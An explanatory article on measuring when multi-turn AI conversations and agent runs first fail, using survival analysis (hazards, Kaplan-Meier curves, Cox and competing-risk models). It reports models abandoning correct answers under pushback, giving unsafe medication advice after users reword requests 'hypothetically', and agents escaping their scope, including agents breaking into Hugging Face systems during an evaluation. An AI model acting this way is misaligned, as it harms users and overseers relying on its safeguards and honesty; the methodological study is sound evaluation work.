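# Measuring when AI conversations fail: failure rates by turn and time to failure

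## What does it mean to measure failure by turn?

Developers and outside researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by holding long conversations with them and checking whether they misbehave. For example, a model might give dangerous instructions or abandon a correct answer because the user keeps objecting. The testers usually report one number, the share of conversations that went well. A smaller group of researchers also records when each conversation went wrong and analyzes those times using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies and engineers use to study the time until a part breaks.

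A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and turns are numbered from 1. Many newer tests concern agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions such as running code or sending e-mail. For agents, the equivalent of a turn is a step, meaning one action. A failure event is any behaviour that the researchers in a study choose to count as misbehaviour, and researchers studying the same model may well choose differently. The pass rate is the share of whole conversations, or whole agent runs, that end without a failure event.

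### Two models with the same pass rate

Suppose a lab tests two models on 100 conversations each, all 10 turns long, and both models pass 70%. Model A fails at the first turn in 30 conversations and never fails in the other 70. Model B has a 3.5% chance of failing at each turn of any conversation in which it hasn't already failed. It fails in about 30 conversations overall, with three or four failures at turn 1 and two or three new ones at turn 10, because fewer conversations remain without a failure.

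The tie at 70% is an accident of the turn limit, the greatest number of turns that the test allows. With other limits, and with the same two patterns of failure, the laboratory would have seen this:

| Turn limit | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 20 | 70% | 49% |
| 40 | 70% | 24% |

So which model is safer depends on how long people talk to it. B is the better choice for a help desk where most exchanges end after three messages. It is the worse choice for a companion app or a long coding session, even though it would score better on a test of single questions. Real models can also look safe on the first question. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open-weight models gave mostly safe replies at turn 1, but the share of safe replies later fell as low as 15%.

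The last two rows of the table are uncertain because the laboratory ran only 10 turns. They hold if A never fails later and B keeps failing at the same rate. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) discusses a sample much like model A, in which half die within a day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. It recommends reporting 50% survival at 1,000 days, the length of the test, and making no claim about survival forever. By the same rule, the laboratory may report that A passes 70% at 10 turns, but the 70% at 40 turns is a guess.

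### Hazard and survival

Two quantities describe the difference between A and B. The hazard, written h(t), is the chance that a conversation fails at turn t, given that it has not failed before. In a test where every conversation runs to the limit, the estimated hazard is the number of first failures at turn t divided by the number of conversations that reached turn t without a failure. For model A, that gives 30/100 at turn 1 and 0/70 at turn 2. Model B has a hazard of 3.5% at every turn.

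The survival curve, written S(t), is the share of conversations that have not yet failed after turn t. The hazards determine it. To be intact after turn 3, a conversation has to get through turn 1, then through turn 2, then through turn 3, and the chances multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For B after three turns this is 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965, or about 0.90. For A it is 0.70 × 1 × 1, or 0.70. The multiplication is correct whether the risk rises, falls or varies irregularly, and it doesn't assume that turns are independent, because each hazard refers only to conversations that have gone well up to that point. An extra assumption is needed only when someone fills in hazards for turns that nobody ran, as in the 40-turn row.

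The full survival curve also determines the hazard at each turn, since h(t) = 1 − S(t)/S(t−1). The pass rate of a 10-turn test is only one point on that curve, S(10), and many different hazard sequences give the same S(10).

Pass rates at two different turn limits can narrow down how the hazard changes over a conversation. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated safety test for agents, the same 180 scenarios ended unsafely in 43.3% of runs with a limit of four turns and in 49.4% with a limit of ten, so the pass rate fell from 56.7% to 50.6%. A constant hazard that matched the four-turn result would be about 13% a turn, and only 24% of runs would then have passed at ten turns, rather than the observed 50.6%. The hazard over turns 5 to 10 was roughly 2% a turn, so these agents resembled model A more than model B.

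This calculation is rough because each limit had its own fresh set of runs, and the simulated attacker, which adapts its messages to the agent's replies, may use its turns differently when it has more of them. The average also covers quite different kinds of risk. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*'s long-horizon instability category, the unsafe share rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, which implies a hazard still near 10% per turn after turn 4.

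A longer test can also change how models rank. *One Battle After Another* (2025) plots survival curves for instruction-following over up to 50 turns. MiniMax-M2 initially kept level with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but its curve dropped sharply after turn 10 and had merged with those of the second tier by turn 15. A test that stopped at turn 10 would have ranked it among the leaders. Newer models have since replaced all three as leaders, so the ranking is out of date, but a short test of newer models could mislead in the same way.

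### The per-turn failure rate is something else

Many studies plot the per-turn failure rate, which is the share of all replies at turn t that fail. The curve looks like a hazard but isn't one, because it includes replies from conversations that have already failed, while a hazard excludes a conversation after its first failure.

How much this matters depends on what a model does after it first fails. Suppose model A fails at turn 1 in its 30 bad conversations and keeps failing until they end. Its per-turn failure rate is then 30% at all ten turns, even though its hazard is zero from turn 2 on. If it instead recovers immediately after turn 1, its hazards are the same, but its per-turn failure rate is 30% at turn 1 and zero afterwards.

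The confusion is worse with model B. If its failures persist, the per-turn failure rate climbs from 3.5% at turn 1 to 30% at turn 10, but only because failed conversations accumulate. The risk to a conversation that hasn't yet failed is the same at turn 10 as at turn 1, though a reader of the graph would naturally conclude that the model gets worse in long conversations. If each failure instead affects only one reply and the risk then returns to 3.5%, the per-turn failure rate stays flat, and 100 conversations contain about 35 failed replies spread over about 30 conversations.

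A medical test shows the gap in real data. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to treat the illness alone and keeps asking for medication advice. They tested eight models on all 500, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3, using the same user messages for each. A ninth model, GPT-4o, judged every reply as safe, leaky (a partial disclosure) or unsafe. On a sample of 400 conversations, its labels agreed with those of physicians 94.3% of the time.

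Pooled over the eight models, the share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. Conversations that were still safe were much less likely to fail at turn 3 than at turn 2, though these per-turn failure rates make the two turns look almost equally dangerous. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe at turn 2, a hazard of 54%. Of the 1,350 still safe after that, 224 turned unsafe at turn 3, a hazard of about 17%. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe replies at turn 3 came from conversations that had already failed.

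Part of the drop from 54% to 17% may reflect which models remained by turn 3. Among conversations that started safely, 24.4% later turned unsafe for Grok 4.3 and 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the weaker models had few safe conversations left by then. The percentages are also poor guides to the leading systems of late 2026, because newer releases have overtaken the models tested, and Jamil and Schmitt switched off extended reasoning where the settings allowed it. The gap between the two measures depends less on which models were tested, because it appears whenever failures tend to persist.

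The right measure depends on the purpose. The per-turn failure rate is needed to add up harm when each unsafe reply does its own damage, as with a new set of dosing instructions, while the hazard is needed to study when a safeguard first fails. Problems arise when a study reports a rising per-turn failure rate and readers mistake it for a rising hazard.

### Where the tools come from

Survival analysis grew out of the life table, which lists the chances of dying at each age. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, counted life tables among the oldest statistical techniques. Kaplan and Meier considered patients after an operation and vacuum tubes on a test bench. In both cases, observation often ends before the patient dies or the tube fails, which statisticians call censoring. Kaplan and Meier showed how to estimate a survival curve despite censoring. They also noted that "death"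 could stand for any event that can be sampled at random, so it could include a chatbot giving in to a user.

Cox added a way to relate the hazard, which he called the "age-specific failure rate", to facts about the individual, such as which treatment a patient received. His formula for discrete time is the same product of (1 − hazard) terms, except that his survivor function at time t includes individuals who fail at t, while Kaplan and Meier's excludes them. S(t) for conversations normally follows Kaplan and Meier.

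The method was applied to chatbots before the current kind of language model existed. *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) had chatbots talk to one another, mixed in conversations between humans, and asked paid online workers to say which speakers were machines. Some workers saw only the first two exchanges and others saw three or five, which allowed the study to estimate how long each bot passed for human. The event counted as "death" was being identified as a machine, which is not misbehaviour in any ordinary sense.

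A closer forerunner is the FlipFlop experiment. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models a classification task, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as the one in the title. On average the models changed 46% of their answers. Of the answers that had been correct, GPT-4 changed 10.4% and Claude 1.3 changed 59.9%, though both models have long been superseded. If failure means a wrong answer, this share is exactly the hazard at turn 2, because conversations with a wrong first answer have already failed and drop out. The experiment had only one round of challenge, so it can't show how the hazard changes over later turns.

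In May 2025, Hong, Byun and colleagues studied longer dialogues in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They introduced Turn of Flip, the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold. The same month, Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a roughly constant hazard, as model B does, and so have a half-life like a radioactive substance. Ord measured half-life in the time a human would need for the task, whereas model B's is measured in turns and is between 19 and 20.

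In October 2025, *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied the full set of survival analysis methods to nine models, counting a failure when a model first abandoned a correct answer. The paper criticized existing tests because, as with models A and B, an aggregate score cannot distinguish a model that fails immediately under mild pressure from one that holds out for many turns.

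During 2026 the technique spread to other kinds of test. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports survival curves over ten turns for small models that handle both images and text, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports survival curves and hazards for agents over 20 steps. The technique is still not usual practice. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) observed in September that researchers commonly summarize long agent tests by whether an attack eventually succeeds. Runs in their own benchmark average 14.7 turns, and some failures came only after several safe steps. But the paper's main table also gives a single rate of unsafe outcomes for each of 13 models, from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

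## How is a failure curve estimated from transcripts?

Estimating a survival curve requires knowing the turn of the first failure in each transcript or, if nothing failed, the last observed turn. When every conversation either fails or runs to the same turn limit, the curve can be calculated by counting the conversations that have not failed by each turn. *SaFeR-Steer* describes a test in which a dialogue fails at the first reply that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, and a dialogue with no such reply in ten turns counts as censored at turn 10. In logs of real users, conversations end at different turns, so the researcher has to decide how to treat those that ended before any failure.

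### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

Take 100 conversations. Five fail at turn 1 and another five at turn 2. Ten users then leave, all from conversations that had gone well, and eight of the remaining 80 conversations fail at turn 3. The Kaplan-Meier method bases each turn's hazard on the conversations still under observation, then multiplies as before:

| Turn | Intact and under observation | First failures | Hazard | S(t) |
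|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 5.3% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 80 | 8 | 10.0% | 0.81 |

S(3) = 0.95 × 90/95 × 72/80 = 0.81

The ten leavers count in the denominators for turns 1 and 2, where their conversations are on record as safe, and nowhere after that.

Counting the leavers as passes would give 82/100, or 0.82, which is too high unless none of them would have failed at turn 3. Dropping them would give 72/90, or 0.80, which is too low because it removes 20 safe turns but keeps every failure. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is equivalent to assuming that the leavers would have failed at turn 3 at the same 10% rate as the rest. One of the ten would then have failed, making 19 failures in 100 and a pass rate of 0.81.

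The one-point gap grows with the number of leavers. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients, with about 31% censored. The true median time to the event was 25. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 25.09, and dropping the censored patients gave 22.06.

### When people leave because things are going badly

The assumption about the leavers is often doubtful. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) discusses patients who move to another hospital because their treatment isn't working. Their follow-up ends just when they have become more likely to stop the drug, which statisticians call informative censoring. A chatbot user who gives up after two evasive replies may be a similar case. If five of the ten leavers would have seen a failure at turn 3, the true S(3)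 is 0.77 rather than 0.81. The bias can also go the other way, since some people leave because they got what they wanted, and their conversations might have continued much longer without a failure.

The transcripts don't show which of these happened. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part IV*, suggest computing the best and worst cases. If no leaver fails at turn 3, S(3) is 0.82, and if all ten do, it is 0.72. They note that the check works best with few leavers, which is also when the bias is small.

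A more ambitious remedy, inverse probability of censoring weighting, gives extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. Suppose that 30 of the 90 users remaining after turn 2 had already complained, and that all ten leavers came from those 30. Of the 20 complainers who stay, five see a failure at turn 3, as do three of the 60 other users. The 20 complainers represent the original 30, so each counts as 1.5 people, and the weighted count is 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 failures among 90 users. The hazard rises from 10% to 11.7%, and S(3) falls to 0.795. As Barenbrug and colleagues warn, the method corrects only for what the researcher recorded, so it can't adjust for annoyance that users never expressed.

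An agent run has no user who can leave, but it can still end early by exhausting its budget. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) allows researchers to treat this as ordinary censoring only if the design fixes the limit in advance and the stop doesn't depend on how the run is going. A limit of 20 steps meets these conditions. A limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, may not meet them when researchers analyse the run by step. A stuck agent tends to write and retry more, so it reaches the token limit at an earlier step than an agent that is doing well. The same problem can arise when a run fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

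An agent that can see how many attempts it has left may behave differently with two than with twenty. Bouke argues that the curve is still valid for the limit the researchers used, but that they can't apply it to another limit without a model of how the agent reacts to the limit.

Another option is to treat the user's departure as the event being measured. *One Battle After Another* gives its simulated user limited patience and plots the share of sessions still active at each turn. This avoids having to guess what would have happened if the users who left had stayed, but the curve then measures how long sessions last, and a long session can still contain an unsafe reply.

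### One row per turn

A survival curve describes a group of conversations. To find out whether hostile users or long prompts raise the risk of failure, researchers usually use regression, and discrete-time hazard regression suits turns best. Each transcript is split into rows, one per turn. A row holds the turn number, any predictors, and a 1 if the conversation failed at that turn or a 0 if it didn't. The rows stop at the first failure or when observation ends. The 100 conversations above make 100 + 95 + 80 = 275 rows, 18 of which contain a 1. Each conversation that left early contributes only two rows, both with a 0, so censoring needs no further treatment.

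The researcher then fits a logistic regression to the rows:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + βx

The fraction in the brackets is the odds of failure. Each turn t has its own constant α(t), and x is a predictor, such as 1 for a hostile user and 0 for a calm one. Without predictors, the fitted hazards are exactly 5/100, 5/95 and 8/80, which reproduce the Kaplan-Meier curve.

Exponentiating the coefficient β gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of failure at every turn but less than doubles the hazard. It raises a hazard of 5% to 9.5% and a hazard of 50% to 67%.

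*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses this model on 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent can wait or take one marshmallow, which ends the run and counts as a failure. An agent that waits until the end receives two. The odds of failing at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child as for agents told to play an adult. If an adult's hazard at some step were 1%, a child's would be about 8%. The eight language models tested, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are small or old by late 2026, so the 8.65 figure probably applies to little else.

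The regression also uses the same step terms for all eight models, so the estimated risk can be higher or lower for one model than another but can't have a different shape over time. Yet the same study found that some models fail mostly at the start and others have a second peak late in the conversation. Letting the step terms differ by model would fix this but would add many more coefficients to estimate.

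Predictors of failure at a given turn have to be measured before that turn's reply. Any total taken over the whole conversation will seem to protect against failure, because a conversation that lasts eight turns contains more words and more changes of topic than one that fails at turn 2. Alligon and colleagues recall a study that made the same mistake. It found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers, but winners had to live long enough to win, and a reanalysis that allowed for this found no significant difference. With one row of data per turn, the researcher can avoid the mistake by entering in each row only what happened before that reply.

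### The Cox and accelerated-failure-time models

The Cox model is the usual choice in medicine. It multiplies the hazard where the logistic model multiplies the odds:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

In the Cox model, the baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. β is estimated by comparing each failed conversation with all the others that were still at risk when it failed. The model treats time as continuous, so exact ties should be rare, yet dozens of conversations may fail at turn 3. Software can handle ties approximately, but the logistic form, which Cox proposed for discrete time, avoids the problem.

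A Cox model relies on the hazard ratio being the same at every turn, an assumption called proportional hazards. If hostile users double the risk at turn 1, they must also double it at turn 8. Models A and B from the previous section violate this assumption badly, because A's hazard is more than eight times B's at turn 1 and zero from then on. A Cox model fitted to all ten turns would give a hazard ratio close to 1, because A's higher hazard at turn 1 and its lower hazard afterward nearly cancel out. A reader who saw only that ratio would conclude that A and B carry the same risk.

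The standard check for whether a predictor's effect changes over a conversation uses Schoenfeld residuals. For each failure, the researcher takes the predictor's value in the conversation that failed and subtracts the value expected from all the conversations at risk. If these differences trend upward or downward over the turns, the effect is changing. Li and colleagues ran this check in their study of abandoned correct answers and found that the effect of one predictor, the change in meaning between consecutive user messages, varied over the conversation (p = 0.03 in their simpler Cox model and 0.02 in the larger one). When an effect varies, researchers can let the coefficient change with the turn or report restricted mean survival time, the average number of turns without failure up to a fixed limit.

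Accelerated-failure-time models describe the time to failure directly:

log T = μ + σε

T is the turn of first failure, μ depends on the predictors, σ sets the spread, and ε is random variation whose distribution the researcher has to choose. A predictor lengthens or shortens the time to failure. For example, if survival among calm users falls to 0.8 by turn 6 and hostility has an acceleration factor of 0.5, survival among hostile users falls to 0.8 by turn 3.

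Li and colleagues relied on these models for their main conclusions, on the grounds that they don't need proportional hazards. That is true of the family in general but not of the Weibull version, which is the one their tuning selected. The Weibull hazard is

h(t) = k × t^(k−1) / λ^k

where k sets whether risk rises or falls over time and λ sets the time scale. The predictors only change λ. When one conversation has twice the λ of another, its hazard is lower by a factor of 2^k at turn 1, at turn 8 and at every turn in between, which is exactly proportional hazards. So agreement between the Cox and Weibull results doesn't show that the findings survive a failure of the assumption. The log-normal and log-logistic versions, which Li and colleagues also fitted, are better checks because their hazard ratios can change over time.

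### Runs that end for another reason

An agent run may also end because the agent finished the task. This is different from censoring because a finished run has no next step at which to fail, whereas a user who left at turn 2 might have seen a failure at turn 3. Completion and failure are competing outcomes, as are failure and a model's decision to end the chat.

Treating completions as censored overestimates the probability of failure. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) illustrates this with a medical example that also applies to AI runs. Suppose that of 100 runs, 40 complete their task, then 30 fail, and the last 30 are still going at the limit. The probability of failure is 30/100, or 0.30. If completions are treated as censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.50, because it divides the 30 failures by the 60 runs still at risk.

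The Aalen-Johansen estimator gets this right. For each step, it multiplies the share of runs that are still going by the chance of failing at that step, then adds up the results:

F(t) = sum over steps u ≤ t of [share still going after step u − 1] × [failures at u / runs at risk at u]

A run stops "going" when it ends in any way, whether by failure or completion. In the example, 0.60 × 30/60 = 0.30.

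If the 30 failures come before the 40 completions, both methods give 0.30. The error therefore depends on the order of events as well as on how many runs finish. It arises when completions come before failures, as happens when agents complete easy tasks quickly and go wrong later on long ones. The error can be large in real data too. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant patients whose estimated five-year risk of relapse was 0.515 when the analysts treated deaths as censoring and 0.316 when they treated them as a competing outcome.

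The figure of 0.50 estimates the share of runs that would fail if none could finish, but only if the finished runs had the same underlying risk as the others. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* says this kind of independence can't be tested. In the hazard regression, a researcher can end a run's rows at completion and still estimate the hazard correctly, since 30 of the 60 runs at risk did fail. The mistake is to treat the failure curve computed from those hazards alone as the share of runs that fail.

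Bouke builds a whole model of agents' loss of control on competing outcomes. At each attempt an agent may complete the task with approved means, stop safely by giving up or asking a human, or escape its scope, meaning that it causes an effect its operator hadn't allowed. Otherwise it carries on. Write s, g and e for the hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape, and h for their sum. If they stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

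F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

With e and s both at 10% and no safe stopping, the probability over ten attempts is about 45%. Treating completion as censoring would raise the estimate to 65%. As the number of attempts grows, the true probability levels off at e/h, or 50%, while the censored estimate approaches 100%.

Safe stopping matters when a task is impossible because the agent can then only escape or give up, and the long-run probability of escape becomes e/(e + g). An agent with a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of giving up at each attempt will eventually escape in half its runs. If the chance of giving up is 9% instead, it will escape in a tenth of them.

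Bouke also splits the escape hazard into the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that the environment allows it. If an agent tries something out of scope on 10% of its attempts and the environment blocks half of those tries, the escape hazard is 5%. A fall in the hazard might mean a better-behaved agent or a better sandbox.

Almost no published evaluations record enough information to use the model. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found none that met all the conditions. Eighty-seven recorded an out-of-scope effect or a broken specification, but only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. Seventy-nine did not separate running out of budget from failure, though this count includes papers that didn't mention the distinction. A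 second coder agreed with the first on such details only about three-quarters of the time, but the overall pattern holds however the doubtful cases are resolved.

The record can also misrepresent an agent that tried to stop. During one cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times. If the data has no field for attempted stops, that run looks like one in which the agent kept going without trying to stop.

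Incident reports have similar gaps. After its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI disclosed that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. The ratio is consistent with the idea that impossible tasks lead agents to overstep their limits, but it can't be converted into a hazard ratio without the number of attempts per task. Part of the difference may also arise because agents spent longer on tasks they couldn't solve.

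### How uncertain is the curve?

For the 100 conversations at the start of this section, Greenwood's formula, the standard calculation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.89 for the S(3) of 0.81. The estimate is less certain at later turns because fewer conversations remain. With ten left, a single failure lowers the curve by a tenth of its current value, and seeing no failures is still compatible with a hazard as high as 26%. Barenbrug and colleagues recommend showing confidence intervals and printing the number still at risk below the curve. They also note that two curves may cross toward the end by chance alone.

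Greenwood's formula assumes the conversations are independent, but benchmark conversations rarely are. Suppose the 100 conversations came from ten prompts, each run ten times, and half the variation in outcomes came from differences between prompts. The usual approximation implies that they would carry about as much information as 18 independent conversations, and the interval would widen to run from about 0.62 to nearly 1. Running each prompt another hundred times would hardly help, because there would still be only ten prompts.

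A simple solution is to bootstrap over prompts. The researcher draws ten prompts at random with replacement, takes all the conversations belonging to each, and recomputes the whole curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each turn form the interval. When comparing two models on the same prompts, the researcher should use the same draw for both, so that a hard prompt affects them equally. Bouke recommends the same approach for agents that share a task or belong to one swarm. Clark and colleagues describe an alternative, the frailty model, which gives each group its own unmeasured level of risk, like the risk family members share because they eat the same diet.

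Li and colleagues computed standard errors for their Cox models by grouping the rows of each conversation, which accounts for correlation between its turns. But the nine language models they tested all answered questions from the same pool of 700, so up to nine conversations share each question, and grouping by question would have been safer. Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, though the published results don't show by how much.

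In a branching test, a tester saves a conversation that is intact after, say, turn 5 and starts many continuations from it, to get data on late turns without rerunning the early ones. The continuations share their first five turns, so the bootstrap has to draw the whole tree of continuations as one unit, together with any other trees grown from the same prompt. The continuations should also count as at risk only from turn 6, because the saved conversation had already survived the first five turns. If the tester adds 50 continuations to 100 ordinary conversations, five of which failed at turn 1, and treats all 150 as starting at turn 1, the estimated hazard at that turn falls from 5% (5 in 100) to 3.3% (5 in 150). Alligon and colleagues describe the same error with patients who join a registry years after birth and could not have appeared in it if they had died earlier.

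## What counts as a failure, and what if the model recovers?

A survival curve shows when conversations first fail, so its shape depends on what the researcher counts as a failure. The choice is easy when an agent either leaks a password or doesn't. It is harder when a model changes its position, because it may have good reason to. It is also hard when a model misbehaves at one turn and behaves well at the next.

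### Turn of Flip and Number of Flips

Hong and colleagues built SYCON Bench to measure sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. Its Turn of Flip metric is the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold. The test has 500 prompts of five turns each. In 100 of them, the model has to defend an assigned side of a debate while the user keeps repeating one sentence of disagreement that contains no argument. Another 200 contain a stereotype that the model should challenge, and the last 200 contain a false belief that it should correct. GPT-4o labels whether each reply keeps to the expected position.

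Some of the published averages for Turn of Flip are below 1, which is impossible if the score is the turn of the first departure, counted from 1. They make sense if the score is the number of replies that held before the first departure, with 5 for a conversation that never departs. On that reading, Turn of Flip is the restricted mean survival time with a limit of five turns, and it equals S(1) + S(2) + … + S(5). Different survival curves can give the same average. A score of 2.5 could mean that half the conversations fail at turn 1 and the rest never do, or that half fail at turn 3 and half at turn 4.

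The second measure, Number of Flips, counts how often a model changes position between one reply and the next. Five replies allow at most four changes. A model that switches to the wrong position at turn 2 and stays there scores 1, while a model that is wrong in every reply scores 0, so a low score is a good result only if Turn of Flip is high.

In the debates, o3-mini held its position for 4.97 turns on average, with 0.01 flips. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, held its position for 0.83 turns, with 2.63 flips. A survival curve can't show these repeated changes because it stops at the first flip. When Qwen was told to argue as a third person called Andrew, it held its position for 4.02 turns.

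The kind of failure mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o held out for 4.67 turns in the debates, 2.92 against false beliefs and 1.23 against stereotypes. Within the families tested, larger models mostly held out longer, and reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts. All 17 models are old by late 2026, and the best debate scores were already close to the maximum, so the debates probably wouldn't show which of the current leading models is better.

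Some of these failures may not be sycophancy. When a model had accepted a false belief, Hong and colleagues asked it directly whether the belief was true. Depending on the model, it correctly answered "false" in 51% to 75% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may not have known the answer, but the curve still counts them as giving in.

### When a model should change its mind

The user in SYCON Bench never offers a valid reason to change position, so every change counts against the model. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this can't distinguish a model that resists empty pressure from one that would ignore good evidence, because both score as not flipping. Hong and colleagues had met a version of this problem with base models, which had no training in following instructions. These models tended to repeat the same text from turn 2 to turn 5 of a debate,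 so the researchers left out their Turn of Flip scores as uninformative.

To test the objection, Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 55 five-turn scenarios in which the user produces valid new evidence partway through. They applied SYCON Bench's flip count, treating the model's first answer as the position it should hold, and found flips in 25 conversations. In 14 of those, their own judge, which reads the whole conversation, found a correct update and nothing else wrong. It marked the other 11 as failures for reasons unrelated to the flip. It also marked nine of the 30 conversations without a flip as failures, because the model had accommodated the user throughout.

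Hong and colleagues didn't design the measure for this use, since SYCON Bench assigns the position to defend and these scenarios don't. In the main *FIGS* evaluation, eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each ran under two sets of instructions, and the judge never recorded a refusal to accept good evidence. So I wouldn't read the result as evidence that current models are stubborn.

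The same evaluation shows that a fix for one kind of failure can cause another, which a researcher who counted only the first kind would miss. When GPT-6 Astra was instructed to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% of the scenarios that tested for them. But it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings, or overrode the user's choices, in 15.5% of the scenarios that tested for coldness, up from 0.9%.

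One remedy is to define two events. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses "unsupported yielding" for abandoning a correct first answer after pushback with no new information, and "rational updating" for correcting a wrong first answer once evidence arrives. Each could have its own curve, because a fast drop would be bad for yielding but good for updating.

Even then, some answers change without any pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models and compared each with a copy that lacked the user's pushback. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers without pushback. If we counted every flip as an effect of pushback, we would wrongly include those changes. The effect of pushback also varied by type and model. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by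 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively.

With reasoning models, the researcher also has to choose whether to label the written reasoning or the final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes conversations in which the reasoning stays correct through eight turns of pressure while the final answer flips to a wrong one. Such a conversation counts as a failure only if the judge labels the answer.

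### Unsafe, then safe again

The 4,000 medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt collected for *TAF-MED* show how much the choice of measure matters when models can recover. The same labels support several different headline figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reply at turn 1 | 26.4% |
| Unsafe reply at turn 2 | 63.0% |
| Unsafe reply at turn 3 | 53.1% |
| At least one unsafe reply | 71.6% |
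| Unsafe later, among the 2,915 that were safe at turn 1 | 61.4% |
| Safe at turn 3, among the 2,521 that were unsafe at turn 2 | 19.6% (495) |

The pass rate is 28.4% if a conversation must contain no unsafe replies, but 46.9% if only the last reply counts. The difference comes from 742 conversations that contained an unsafe reply but didn't end with one.

Whether those 742 should pass depends on the harm. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.6 first refused to name an antibiotic for a dangerous dental infection, then listed several at turn 2, when the user asked "hypothetically". At turn 3 it refused again, which was a safe reply, but it pointed out that the names were already in the conversation. The user still had them, so the first unsafe reply is the event that matters here. Recovery would count for more if the failure were a rude remark or a wrong answer that the model then corrected.

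The main figures don't count partial disclosures, which get the middle label "leaky", as failures. Counting them raises the share of conversations with a failure from 71.6% to 78.7%. Among conversations that started safely, the later failure rate rises from 67.4% to 84.1% for GPT-5.4 but only from 96.2% to 98.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first turn says little about how well a model will hold up. The last column below comes from the published counts of each sequence of labels:

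| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe later, if safe at turn 1 | Safe at turn 3, if unsafe at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 24.4% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 38.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 67.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 81.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 96.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% | 16.3% |
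| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 79.5% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were almost tied at turn 1, but GPT-5.4 was much more likely to fail later and about half as likely to recover. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5.4 Mini at turn 1 but then failed in nearly every conversation it had begun safely. The two rankings are related, since only four of the 28 pairs of models change order and the best four models keep their places. But a first-turn test measures whether a model refuses a direct request, while later turns measure whether it still refuses when the user rewords the request. Among conversations that were safe at turn 1, 79.9% failed at turn 2 when the user asked what someone else would receive, compared with 21.5% when the user asked about getting the drug from a pharmacy.

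The percentages also depend on the test settings. In an earlier collection with less uniform settings, GPT-5.4's later failure rate was 17.7 percentage points higher.

### A two-state model

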